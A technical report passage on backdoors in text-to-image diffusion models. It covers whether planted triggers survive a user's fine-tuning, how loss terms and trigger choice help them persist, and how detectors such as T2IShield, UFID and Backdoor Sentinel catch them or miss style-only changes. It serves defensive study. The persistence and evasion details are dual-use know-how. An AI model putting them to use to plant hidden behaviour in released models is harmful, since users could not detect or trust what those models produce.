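The effect depends a lot on the method. In the second row, the share of unsafe images fell slightly, although the share with nudity rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. With SDD, a more aggressive removal method, some fine-tuned models produced up to 70% unsafe images. The researchers also varied the number of training pictures from five upwards. Large sets led to more unsafe images in the end, but small sets, like the dog owner's, weakened the safeguards within the first steps.

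Nudity came back early in fine-tuning, before the model had learned the cartoon style, which suggests a cause. When the researchers subtracted the fine-tuning adapter's weights from the original model, it drew less nudity than before. They conclude that the adapter had partly learned the reverse of the safety training. If so, removal methods leave the concept in the model and only block access to it. They propose storing the safety training in a separate LoRA, detaching it during fine-tuning and reattaching it afterwards.

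Kim and colleagues saw something similar in FLUX.1. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on the Pokémon pictures, 25% of its images contained artists' signatures, up from 3%, although the training pictures had none. The prompts asked for signatures, so fine-tuning had restored an ability the model rarely showed before. They give sample images of nudity from FLUX.1 but no rate. Black Forest Labs hasn't disclosed how it made the model safe, so we can only infer that these pictures were ever suppressed.

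#### Telling the two apart

Kim and colleagues weren't looking for backdoors, but their results suggest some ways to tell a backdoor from suppressed nudity that returns during fine-tuning. The simplest is to keep the original download and run the prompt that produced the unwanted content on it. A backdoor of the kind described so far is present before any fine-tuning, so the original should produce the target content too. Suppressed nudity should be rare in the original and become more common as fine-tuning continues.

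The user can also change the prompt one phrase at a time while keeping the starting noise the same. If "a dog on a beautiful lawn" gives a naked person and "a dog on a green lawn" never does, "beautiful lawn" is acting as a trigger. Nudity that has merely returned should appear across many prompts, especially ones about people or bodies, and shouldn't depend on an unrelated word.

Another test is to fine-tune a trusted copy of the same base model on the same five photos. If that copy also starts to draw nudes, fine-tuning could have caused them without an attacker. This test works only if the trusted copy has had the same safety training as the one she downloaded.

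Fine-tuning can restore only content the model had already learned, so it could bring back nudity, signatures or perhaps the face of a politician whom the developer had removed, but it shouldn't link a lawn to that politician. If a picture unrelated to the prompt or the user's photos returns whenever one phrase appears, that is strong evidence of a planted association.

None of these tests is foolproof. The user may never find the trigger phrase, and a publisher could in principle defeat the first test by designing a backdoor that activates only after fine-tuning. A publisher could also deliberately suppress nudity badly and wait for users to restore it. This would look exactly like an accidental failure, and only evidence about the publisher could show whether it was deliberate.

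## Whether the backdoor survives the user's fine-tuning

A user who runs a downloaded checkpoint unchanged gets any backdoor its publisher left in it. The dog owner first trains the model on her five photos, which might weaken or remove the backdoor. If fine-tuning usually does this, the threat hardly affects people who fine-tune. Two of the published results on this question seem to contradict each other.

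### A patch that stayed and backdoors that faded

Zhai and colleagues planted their landscape patch in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 4,000 training steps, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary captioned pictures from the web. Throughout, they checked whether the trigger still produced the patch by measuring the mean squared error between the corner of each generated picture and the original patch, which is 0 for a perfect copy. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the error was only 0.068, and they concluded that the backdoor withstands normal fine-tuning.

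Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite after far less training. They planted backdoors in separate models using BadT2I, Huang and colleagues' personalization attack, and EvilEdit. Most of their experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then fine-tuned each model as a user might, training it with DreamBooth on photos of one subject for 50 steps and updating both the text encoder and the denoiser.

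They scored the results with DINO, the image network that Ruiz and colleagues used to measure likeness. DINO turns each picture into a list of features, and two pictures with the same features get a similarity of 1. One score compares the generated pictures with the user's photos, and another compares them with the attacker's target. The last column gives a CLIP score, which measures how well the generated pictures match a written description of the target.

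| Model that the user fine-tuned | Likeness to the user's subject | Likeness to the target | Fit with the target's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.215 |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.212 |
| BadT2I, object | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.218 |
| BadT2I, style | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.208 |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.223 |
| EvilEdit | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.219 |
| PersGuard, object | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.307 |

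Liu and colleagues designed their own method, PersGuard, to survive fine-tuning. They write that the user's training effectively erased the older backdoors. The first and last columns mostly support this, since the scores are close to the clean model's. The exception is BadT2I's object backdoor, whose pictures looked noticeably less like the user's subject.

The middle column is harder to interpret because a clean model's score depends heavily on the subject and the target. All the older attacks score well above the clean model's 0.21, so some trace of the backdoors may have remained. But in other tests in the same paper, clean models scored about 0.40 for objects and about 0.6 for faces. The table also has no scores from before the fine-tuning, so an attack that looks erased may have been weak from the start. Most of these attacks can fairly be called "largely erased", but "erased" is too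 strong.

Liu and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose earlier learning when it trains on something new, but that can't be the whole explanation. If new training simply weakened old associations, 10,000 steps should have damaged the patch more than 50 steps damaged the other backdoors.

### Whether the user trains on the trigger

The two results are consistent if fine-tuning removes a backdoor mainly when the user trains on the trigger. This is an inference from comparing the studies, and nobody appears to have tested it across several attacks.

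In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was the user's identifier, which appeared in every caption the user trained on, so fine-tuning directly taught the model a new meaning for those words. Zhai and colleagues used a zero-width space as the trigger. Web captions almost never contain that character, so their fine-tuning did not train the model to stop associating it with the patch.

The best evidence comes from a test by Zhai and colleagues. When they added the trigger to 20% or 50% of the captions, the backdoor weakened, most quickly with the trigger at the start. Every run used the same model, patch and source of pictures, so the difference must come from whether and where the trigger appeared in the captions.

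A rough calculation shows why this matters. When the user takes one small training step, the model's prediction for a triggered prompt changes by about

$$\Delta\epsilon_{tr} \approx -\eta\,J_{tr}J_u^{T}r_u$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $r_u$ is the model's error on the user's pictures. The matrix $J_{tr}$ describes how the weights affect the predictions for the triggered prompt, and $J_u$ describes how they affect the predictions for the user's captions. If the two sets of predictions depend on the weights in unrelated ways, the product of the matrices is close to zero and the backdoor stays much as it was. If the user's captions contain the trigger, the product is large, and each step moves the predictions for the triggered prompt towards the user's pictures.

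The backdoor also stays if $r_u$ is small, because a model that already fits the user's pictures has little to learn from them. This may have helped the patch survive, because Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned on the same web collection they had used to plant the backdoor. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 had also used that collection for the last stage of training, according to its model card. A user's photos of her own dog would differ much more from the model's training data.

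The studies differ in other ways that could matter. Liu and colleagues also trained the text encoder and used a later version of Stable Diffusion. Zhai and colleagues tested persistence only for their patch backdoor, which was the easiest to plant, and not for their object or style backdoors.

### What this means for "[V] dog" and "beautiful car"

If this explanation is right, a "[V] dog" backdoor should fade quickly when the dog owner chooses the same identifier, since all five of her captions contain it. A "beautiful car" backdoor should last much longer, because none of her captions contains either word. She could trigger it months later by asking for a picture of her dog in a beautiful car.

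The phrase "beautiful dog" is an intermediate case, because her captions contain "dog" but not "beautiful". DreamBooth tends to make every dog look like hers, which could accidentally weaken the backdoor. The rehearsal pictures that limit this drift would then also help preserve the backdoor. None of the experiments in this section covers such a case.

Whether the backdoor survives also depends on how the publisher planted the phrase. In the textual-inversion form of Huang and colleagues' attack, "beautiful car" has its own entry in the dictionary. The dog owner's training doesn't directly adjust that entry unless one of her captions contains the phrase. But it can change the denoiser that turns the entry into a picture, so the target might come out distorted.

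After fine-tuning, the first half of their example prompt, "[V] dog standing on the beautiful lawn", should produce her dog and the second half the naked person, so the picture could show either or both. A success rate measured with the trigger alone doesn't show which is most likely.

### PersGuard, a backdoor designed to survive

PersGuard is a backdoor designed for protection. Anyone with a few photos of an actor can teach a model to draw him in scenes that never happened. Earlier defences add faint noise to photos before publication, so that a model trained on them produces poor pictures. These defences work much less well if the person misusing the photos also has clean copies or alters the images before training.

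Liu and colleagues propose that the company releasing the model plant a backdoor in it. If someone fine-tunes the model on protected photos, it draws something else, such as Superman in place of an actor. If someone fine-tunes it on other photos, the backdoor should disappear and personalization should work normally.

The researchers tried three kinds of target content. One adds a warning patch with a red exclamation mark, another leaves only the background, and the third replaces the subject with something else, for example a dog with a rabbit. All three use a weighted sum of three losses:

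$$L = L_{BB} + \lambda_1 L_{PP} + \lambda_2 L_{BR}$$

The first is the backdoor behaviour loss. For the rabbit, it is

$$L_{BB} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{id}) - \hat{\epsilon}(z_t,t,c_{tar})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $c_{id}$ is the embedding of a prompt with "[V] dog" and $c_{tar}$ that of the same prompt with "rabbit". The frozen clean model $\hat{\epsilon}$ provides the right answer, as in BadT2I's object backdoor. The prior preservation loss, $L_{PP}$, compares the two models on prompts for an ordinary dog and penalises any difference.

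The backdoor retention loss is the new part:

$$L_{BR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{train}) - \epsilon\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ comes from the protected photos, and $c_{train}$ is the embedding of the caption that a user will probably train with. This is the main part of the DreamBooth loss, so the protector has already done much of the user's training for her. When she starts, the model's error on those photos is already low, so $r_u$ in the earlier formula is small. Her training therefore barely changes the weights, and the rabbit stays.

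The model can probably satisfy both losses because they apply to different inputs, even though the behaviour loss links "[V] dog" to a rabbit and the retention loss links it to the real dog. The retention loss uses a standard caption and noisy versions of the real photos, while the behaviour loss uses many different prompts and pictures of rabbits. When a user types a new prompt and the model starts from pure noise, the inputs are more like those of the behaviour loss. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would also account for the method's trouble with unfamiliar captions.

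#### How much the retention loss adds

Liu and colleagues removed each loss in turn and repeated the user's fine-tuning to see what that loss contributes. The last column compares the model's ordinary pictures of the same class with the clean model's.

| Losses used | Likeness to the protected subject | Likeness to the target | Ordinary pictures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
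| Behaviour and prior preservation | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour and retention | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Without the retention loss, the fine-tuned model drew the protected subject almost perfectly, so 50 steps of fine-tuning had undone most of the backdoor. Adding the loss moved the pictures clearly towards the target. The prior preservation loss had almost no effect on whether the backdoor survived, but it kept ordinary pictures closer to the original.

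Likeness scores vary widely between subjects, so they are only useful for comparisons within the same test. The full method's score of 0.77, for example, is much worse for the protector than the 0.30 in the earlier table.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the test on other models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer, the backdoor reduced the likeness to the protected subject from 0.74 to 0.29. For five people's faces on a single model, the scores fell from 0.75–0.91 to 0.51–0.55, while the likeness to Superman rose to at least 0.95. A backdoor can therefore survive personalization on some newer models too, provided the publisher prepares for the user's photos.

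#### When the user picks other words

The basic version of PersGuard assumes that the protector knows the user's identifier, class word and caption. Liu and colleagues tested it without this knowledge by training with the caption "A picture of xyz puppy". They also tested versions trained on a wider range of words. The table shows likeness to the protected subject, so lower scores mean better protection. SimAC is an older method that adds noise to the photos.

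| Method | Expected words | Unexpected words |
|---|---|---|
| Basic PersGuard | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| With 10 identifiers and generic class names | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| With 5 caption templates | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| With both | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| SimAC | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The basic version failed when the user changed the words. Varied captions helped far more than varied identifiers, but worked somewhat less well when the user chose the expected words. By this measure, SimAC protected better against unexpected words than Liu and colleagues' combined version, which they describe as the best in every setting. SimAC did worse (0.88 against 0.56) when the user had photos that the protector had never altered.

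The user's prompts contained "xyz puppy" and not the original trigger, so the backdoor may still have been in the model without being activated. The high score for unexpected words therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

#### When the photos show another dog

A malicious publisher doesn't have the dog owner's photos, so the most relevant test uses unprotected pictures. Liu and colleagues trained a model with the rabbit kind of backdoor on photos of a different subject from the same class, using the trigger as the identifier. After 50 steps, the likeness to the new subject was 0.78, slightly better than the clean model's 0.74. The likeness to the target was 0.50, close to the clean model's 0.46.

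This strongly suggests that fine-tuning on the dog owner's own photos would remove a "[V] dog" backdoor, even one trained with a retention loss. With the warning patch, likeness to the user's subject fell to 0.54, but likeness to the target didn't rise, so the backdoor may have harmed the picture without adding a recognisable patch.

A publisher could still use a retention loss against people who train on predictable subjects. Many users might want to personalize a model with photos of a head of state or a famous footballer, and those photos are easy to collect. The publisher wouldn't need the same photos as the user. In one test, the protector trained on two thirds of a subject's photos and the user on the remaining third, and the combined version still offered some protection.

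Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their technique, and they call for verified requests and open disclosure. If a company planted such backdoors secretly, users would have a model with hidden behaviour and no way to check it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether backdoors persist when a checkpoint passes through several people who each add their own. These backdoors can interfere with one another and damage the model's ordinary pictures.

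The Hydra attack searches for rare words that work as triggers without disturbing other concepts, then trains both the text encoder and the denoiser. Each trigger works only next to a particular word. For example, a rare word in front of "sunglass" produces an image of a sandwich.

In the main test, eight attackers using the same method modified Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another. Human judges counted 98.8% of Hydra's triggered images as successes with 50 backdoors in the model, and 97.5% with 500. EvilEdit's success rate fell from 78.3% to 25.8%, and Rickrolling's from 74.2% to 62.7%. The judges rated only 100 images per model, with one person per image. EvilEdit's results are also identical for three sets of prompts, so they may come from a single measurement.

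Wang and colleagues then planted Hydra in a model and modified that model with five other attacks. Hydra's success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2%. This shows that a backdoor can survive a lot of later changes aimed at other triggers and targets, although such changes aren't the same as a user's fine-tuning.

Lu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the False Trade-off*, use a technique against catastrophic forgetting to help the attacker. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier behaviour:

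$$L_{EWC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the original value of a weight, $\theta_i$ is its new value and $F_i$ is its estimated importance. The attacker uses this penalty to keep the text encoder's ordinary behaviour while teaching it the trigger. With a constant penalty, the encoder never learned the trigger in models that already had a style adapter. Lu and colleagues' adaptive version, which relaxes the penalty when the model learns the backdoor too slowly, succeeded close to 100% of the time.

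The table covers these attacks and two from earlier in this report: SemBD, whose trigger is the meaning of a scene, and IBA (*Trigger without Trace*), whose trigger is a grammatical structure.

| Attack | Model | Training by the user | Steps | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | Apparently Stable Diffusion 1.5 | All weights or a LoRA | Given only in a graph | 98.8% in the main test | Falls gradually, less with LoRA |
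| SemBD | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | All weights or a LoRA, on Pokémon pictures | Given only in a graph | 100% | Above 90% throughout |
| IBA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | – | 97.5% | – |
| Adaptive EWC | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a style LoRA | None after the attack (10,000 steps of LoRA training came before it) | – | Close to 100% | – |

Only the first two rows report what happens when a user fine-tunes a model that already has a backdoor. Lu and colleagues did the style training before the attack, so their experiment shows that a publisher can add a backdoor to a model that already has a style adapter. They also counted successes by comparing embeddings, which is a less direct test than looking for the target in a picture.

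The SemBD result fits the explanation based on captions. Chen and colleagues used a trigger about a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, which captions for pictures of Pokémon are unlikely to describe, so little of the new training competed with the backdoor. Hydra's rare words are also unlikely to appear in a user's captions, but Wang and colleagues still saw its backdoor weaken as fine-tuning went on. Training on the trigger therefore seems to be the fastest way to remove a backdoor, but not the only way.

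Zhang and colleagues placed IBA's backdoor in the text encoder, so whether it survives should depend on which part of the model the user trains. If the dog owner trains only the denoiser, the encoder will still turn a sentence with the right grammar into the embedding of the target prompt. Training on her five photos is unlikely to make the denoiser forget how to draw the Eiffel Tower, so the backdoor would probably survive. If she trains the encoder too, her captions might change how it responds to that grammar, so the result is harder to predict.

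### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change any of the weights that hold the backdoor, but LoRA freezes those weights and only trains an update that is added to them.

Training an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so they still contain the publisher's association between the trigger and the hidden content. The adapter stops that content from appearing only if it cancels the association, which is unlikely when the trigger is missing from the training captions. If the user later removes the adapter or reduces its strength, any cancellation is lost or weakened, and the backdoor can return.

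The experiments mostly support this. Wang and colleagues found that LoRA weakened Hydra less than full fine-tuning did, especially after many steps. SemBD stayed above 90% with both. PersGuard also worked about equally well with both methods. Likeness to the protected subject was 0.37 after LoRA training and 0.34 after ordinary DreamBooth.

This comparison is hard to make fair because the same number of steps can change a model by very different amounts, depending on the learning rate and the size of the adapter. A weak LoRA might preserve the backdoor only because it has learned very little, even about the user's dog. A better test would train with each method until the images of the dog were equally good, then measure how well the backdoor still works.

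Textual inversion should preserve a backdoor better than any other fine-tuning method, because it leaves every existing weight in the model unchanged, but the backdoor may not be triggered afterwards. PersGuard reports much weaker protection after textual inversion than after the other methods, with a likeness to the protected subject of 0.66, against 0.79 for a clean model. Liu and colleagues think this is because their backdoor is in the denoiser, while textual inversion learns only an embedding. The new embedding can steer the frozen denoiser towards the subject without using the words that trigger the backdoor.

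The user in that case has avoided the backdoor without removing it, which would be bad for a company that wants to protect an actor's face. It would be equally bad for the dog owner if the trigger were "beautiful lawn", because her new word would work but the backdoor would be as strong as when she downloaded the model.

### How closely the tests resemble real use

Nobody appears to have published a full test of Huang and colleagues' scenario, in which a user fine-tunes a backdoored model on a few pet photos and then types an ordinary trigger phrase. Each existing test covers part of it.

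| Test | Close to the dog owner's case | Different from it |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I's patch | The captions lack the trigger | Varied web pictures, an invisible trigger and a patch as the target |
| PersGuard's comparison | Personalization with photos of one subject | The trigger is in every caption, and training lasts only 50 steps |
| SemBD | The trigger is a scene that people might describe | Many pictures in one cartoon style |
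| Hydra | Both full fine-tuning and LoRA | Rare words that few people would type |

PersGuard's tests used only 50 training steps, which is unusually few. Hugging Face's DreamBooth guide uses 400 for its dog example. More steps should remove even more of a backdoor whose trigger is in the captions. They could also weaken other triggers if they change the model enough to give worse results on ordinary prompts, but a user would probably stop before then because her pictures would get worse.

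It is also uncertain whether a protective backdoor, meant to prevent misuse, would survive fine-tuning. In their tests of PersGuard, one such backdoor, Liu and colleagues limited the user's training to 50 steps to prevent overfitting, where a model copies its training photos too closely. Someone determined to misuse the model could accept some overfitting and train for longer, so the results don't show that PersGuard would stop them.

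Large training sets are also more likely to include the trigger by chance. If a trigger appears in one caption out of 10,000 on average, a set of five captioned photos has about a 0.05% chance of containing it, while a set of 10,000 has a 63% chance of containing it at least once. But one caption probably isn't enough to remove a backdoor, since Zhai and colleagues added the trigger to at least a fifth of the captions in their tests. A company that trains on many photos of lawns is therefore more likely to weaken a "beautiful lawn" backdoor than one that trains on photos of shovels.

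These tests also measured patches, rabbits, sandwiches and similar subjects rather than political or explicit content. A famous politician's face might persist longer, because the model could already generate it before the attack and fine-tuning on a dog wouldn't remove that ability. A private individual's face that the publisher trained into the model from a few photos might fade sooner. The experiments don't directly support either idea.

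These fine-tuning tests also leave out the newest models, including FLUX.2 klein and Krea 2. A hobbyist may well leave those models' large text encoders untrained to save memory, and any backdoor in the encoder would then survive. PersGuard's results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 are the best evidence so far that persistence isn't limited to the old U-Net design, but they depend on a retention loss.

The missing experiment would take little compute. A researcher could plant a backdoor triggered by "beautiful lawn" in a model, fine-tune the model on five dog photos for several hundred steps, and compare the pictures the trigger produces before and after. Repeating this with "[V] dog" as the trigger and all other settings the same would show directly how much the backdoor's survival depends on the words in the captions.

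## Finding and removing a backdoor before use

The dog owner has downloaded a checkpoint and wants to know whether it has a backdoor before she trains it on her five photos. File scans and signatures don't check what images the weights produce, so she has to examine the model itself. The easiest first step is to compare it with its stated base model.

### Comparing the checkpoint with its base

Comparing a model's dictionary with CLIP's original exposes the textual-inversion form of Huang and colleagues' attack, which gives "beautiful car" its own entry. The original has 49,408 entries, so a 49,409th is easy to spot. The added entry also shows the trigger, because the tokenizer can match the phrase only if the dictionary contains it as readable text. A user can type the phrase into a prompt, see what appears and delete the entry. This removes the backdoor completely without reducing image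 quality, because the rest of the model is identical to the clean version.

A user should compare the dictionary's stored vectors as well as its words, since a changed vector gives an old word a new meaning. Neither comparison detects the DreamBooth form of the attack, which doesn't change the dictionary.

Subtracting the original weights from the published ones can do more than show which parts changed, because some attacks should leave a recognisable pattern. EvilEdit replaces a matrix $W$ with $W^*$, and solving its formula for a trigger with a single embedding vector gives

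$$W^*-W = \frac{W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^{T}}{\lVert c_{tr}\rVert_2^2+\lambda}$$

Every row of this difference is a multiple of $c_{tr}$, the trigger's own embedding. In principle, a user could recover that embedding from the difference and look for the phrase that best matches it. TWIST should leave a similar trace, because it adds the product of two vectors to one layer. This follows from the published formulas, but nobody appears to have tested it as a detector. Detection would be harder on a checkpoint that has also had a lot of legitimate training, since the edit would be a small part of the total difference. Subtraction reveals little about BadT2I, which trains the whole denoiser, as many legitimate publishers do.

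Small differences everywhere are normal. Converting a model to a more compact number format changes almost every weight slightly.

A user doesn't always have a clean original to compare a model against. If a company trained the model from scratch, its release is the first version. A merge of six models has six originals, some of which may no longer be on the hubs. The user may still be able to compare part of the model. For example, FLUX.2 klein's text encoder is Qwen3, which Alibaba also publishes separately, so she can compare that part even without an earlier version of the denoiser. If an original is available and she doesn't need what the publisher added, she can use the original instead.

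### Reading the attention maps

Other methods don't need an original and check whether a particular prompt has set off a backdoor. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this by examining the denoiser's cross-attention maps, one for each token. When a clean model draws a dog on a beach, the map for "dog" is usually strongest where the dog is, and the map for "beach" around it.

When a prompt contains a trigger, the cross-attention maps of all its tokens take on nearly the same shape. Wang and colleagues call this the assimilation phenomenon. Their explanation is that the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce its own content.

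T2IShield records each token's map at all 50 denoising steps and averages over the steps. This gives one map $M^{(i)}$ per token. It then measures how far these maps lie from their common average $\bar{M}$:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar{M}\rVert_F$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, and the double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences. A low $F$ means the maps look alike. T2IShield flags the prompt if $F$ is below 2.5.

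A second version measures in more detail how the maps vary together and passes the result to a classifier. Training the classifier involved 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, so this version needs examples of known backdoors.

They tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, a 2023 attack that they planted through a LoRA. The triggers and targets in the test did not appear in the training examples. They scored the results with F1, which has a maximum of 100 and combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags). The simple threshold scored 95.0 on Rickrolling and 78.0 on VillanDiffusion. The classifier averaged 88.9 over the two attacks. Both versions add less than 0.3% to the time it takes to generate a picture.

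These scores depend on which attack the classifier was trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it only on VillanDiffusion, it detected 67.6% of the Rickrolling prompts, compared with 88.5% when they trained it on Rickrolling. The dog owner doesn't know which attack a publisher might have used, so the lower figure fits her situation better.

#### Finding the word responsible

After T2IShield flags a prompt, it searches for the trigger by splitting the prompt in half. It generates a picture from the first half and uses CLIP to compare it with the original picture. If the two are similar enough, the trigger must be in that half. Otherwise, it tries the second half, and it keeps splitting until one token is left. If neither half reproduces the picture, it treats the alarm as false. The search took about 39 seconds per prompt and scored an F1 of 86.4.

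The test was designed for one-token triggers, so a "false alarm" result doesn't rule out a longer trigger phrase. Splitting "beautiful car" in half, for example, could separate the two words that together set off the backdoor.

### Measuring how similar the outputs are

Reading attention maps requires access to the model's internals. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses only prompts and generated images, so it also works on a model that runs on someone else's server.

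UFID adds random, unrelated phrases to the prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", and generates a picture for each version. With a clean prompt, the additions change the picture a lot. If a backdoor dictates the picture, they barely matter. An image encoder such as CLIP turns each of the $n$ pictures $y$ into a vector $f(y)$, and UFID compares every pair. Apart from a constant factor, its score is the average similarity:

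$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{m<k}\cos\big(f(y_m),f(y_k)\big)$$

A score above a threshold counts as a sign of a backdoor, and the user needs a few clean prompts to set that threshold. In the developers' tests, using more than about four variations improved results little, but even with four, each check takes several times as much computation as generating one image.

Guan and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report AUC, the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 means guessing. On their first set of prompts, the AUC was 0.96 for VillanDiffusion, 0.90 for Rickrolling when it replaced the whole prompt and 0.87 when it changed one attribute, and 0.82 for Huang and colleagues' personalization attack. The personalization attack is the most relevant to the dog owner, and UFID missed 28% of its triggered prompts at the threshold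 they chose.

### Why small changes escape

Both methods look for a trigger that takes over the whole picture. To see how the methods perform when the trigger doesn't do this, Jiang and colleagues tested them on their split backdoor, CBACT2I, and on Rickrolling. They used 3,000 prompts, 60 of which contained the trigger. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Detector | CBACT2I, preset image | CBACT2I, Van Gogh style | Rickrolling, whole prompt | Rickrolling, one attribute |
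|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, threshold | 97.5 | 14.3 | 97.6 | 15.7 |
| T2IShield, classifier | 93.6 | 13.8 | 95.2 | 13.5 |
| UFID | 87.2 | 16.5 | 88.5 | 17.0 |

A backdoor that changes only the style of an image, such as by turning a dog on a beach into a Van Gogh version of the same scene, can evade both T2IShield and UFID. The attention map for "dog" can stay on the dog, so T2IShield detects nothing unusual. Adding "Iron Man" to the prompt can still change the content, so UFID finds normal variation between images. A political slant of the kind Naseh and colleagues planted, such as a president with a red tie, also leaves most of the picture unchanged and would probably evade both detectors for the same reason.

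The exact scores are somewhat doubtful. An F1 of 97.5 allows only three errors in 3,000 prompts. In the T2IShield developers' test on Rickrolling, which used the same threshold, about 8% of clean prompts raised a false alarm, judging by the precision and recall. At that rate, 2,940 clean prompts would produce about 230 false alarms and an F1 of about 33. Jiang and colleagues may have used easier prompts or calculated the score differently.

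The low scores are also ambiguous. An F1 score of 14.3 could mean that T2IShield caught 5 of the 60 triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 5 clean ones, or that it caught 30 and wrongly flagged 330. For Rickrolling's attribute attack, Guan and colleagues measured a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81 with UFID. If they tested equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, the same detection and false-alarm rates on Jiang and colleagues' set would give an F1 of about 15, close to the 17.0 in the table. UFID may therefore detect changed attributes better than that score suggests, and the score may be low mainly because so few prompts contained the trigger.

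### False alarms when triggers are rare

When triggers are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. In a set of 3,000 prompts, 60 of them triggered, a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would raise 57 true alarms and 147 false ones. Only 28% of its alarms would be real, and its F1 score would be 43. On a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, its F1 score would be 95.

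Real users' prompts would probably contain a trigger far less often than one time in 50. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a million prompts would produce 95 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones.

How much false alarms matter depends on who runs the detector. The dog owner might test 200 prompts, get ten false alarms and check those pictures in a minute. At the same rate, a website that generates a million pictures would get 50,000 false alarms, too many for a person to check, though it could automatically discard each flagged picture and generate another from a reworded prompt.

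She also has to think of the right prompts to test. A detector that checks one prompt at a time can't flag "beautiful lawn" until somebody types it. She can at least try her planned identifier, phrases she and her customers often use, and the sample prompts on the model's page.

### Cleaning up the prompt

Some triggers are easy to remove without detecting them. A program can delete zero-width spaces and replace Cyrillic lookalikes with Latin letters before the text encoder sees the prompt. This would spoil a prompt in Russian but wouldn't harm one in English.

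Removing suspicious words works less well. Jiang and colleagues tried ONION, a language-model defence that deletes words that look out of place. At its strictest setting, it removed their Cyrillic trigger 31% of the time and the word "McDonald" 26% of the time. It also deleted so many useful words that the FID worsened from about 18 to about 23.

Users can also make small random changes to the characters or words in every prompt. According to *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), this is very effective at stopping a trigger from working but poor at showing which prompts contained one. This method may be enough for a user who only wants safe pictures.

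### Newer detectors

T2IShield averages the attention maps over all the steps. A newer detector from the same group follows how attention changes during generation. It is intended as a single method that works whether the backdoor is in the text encoder, the denoiser or a LoRA.

BackdoorDM, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, gives a reason to look beyond the averaged maps. Two of its four defences apply to text-to-image models: T2IShield and the random changes to the prompt. The researchers' visualised attention maps showed the assimilation pattern for a backdoor that produces one fixed image, but not when EvilEdit replaced one object with another.

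*Backdoor Sentinel* looks at the noise that the denoiser predicts. For a prompt $c$, its detector measures how much the prediction changes between neighbouring steps:

$$\text{TNC}_t(c) = \text{MSE}\big(\hat{\epsilon}_t(c),\,\hat{\epsilon}_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. The TNC curve stays steady with clean prompts but jumps at some steps when a trigger pushes the picture towards the target. The detector estimates the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of normal changes from 500 clean prompts. It then flags a prompt if the change at any monitored step exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$, where $k_t$ varies between 2.5 and 6.

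NaviT2I, a 2025 detection method by Zhai and others, hides one token at a time and checks for unusually large changes in the denoiser's internal signals. The table gives the accuracy of NaviT2I and four other detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, as measured by NaviT2I's developers. Guessing would score 50% if half of the test prompts contained a trigger.

| Detector | BadT2I, one-token trigger | BadT2I, longer trigger | EvilEdit | VillanDiffusion | Personalization, DreamBooth form |
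|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, threshold | 51.6% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 63.7% | 53.1% |
| T2IShield, classifier | 50.9% | 51.1% | 49.1% | 72.4% | 59.1% |
| UFID | 50.9% | 58.9% | 54.2% | 91.9% | 66.7% |
| NaviT2I | 91.4% | 74.5% | 63.4% | 93.9% | 52.7% |
| Backdoor Sentinel | 93.8% | 91.2% | 74.4% | 96.2% | 74.9% |

T2IShield and UFID do little better than guessing on BadT2I and EvilEdit. *Backdoor Sentinel* attributes this to targets that change only part of the image. Its own method does clearly better in these tests, but it is still wrong about a quarter of the time on EvilEdit and the DreamBooth attack.

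Comparing the noise predicted for clean prompts with the noise predicted for the prompts under test requires only a log of the predictions, not access to the weights. Both sets of prompts have to use the same guidance scale, because a different scale changes the size of the predicted noise and makes the comparison unreliable.

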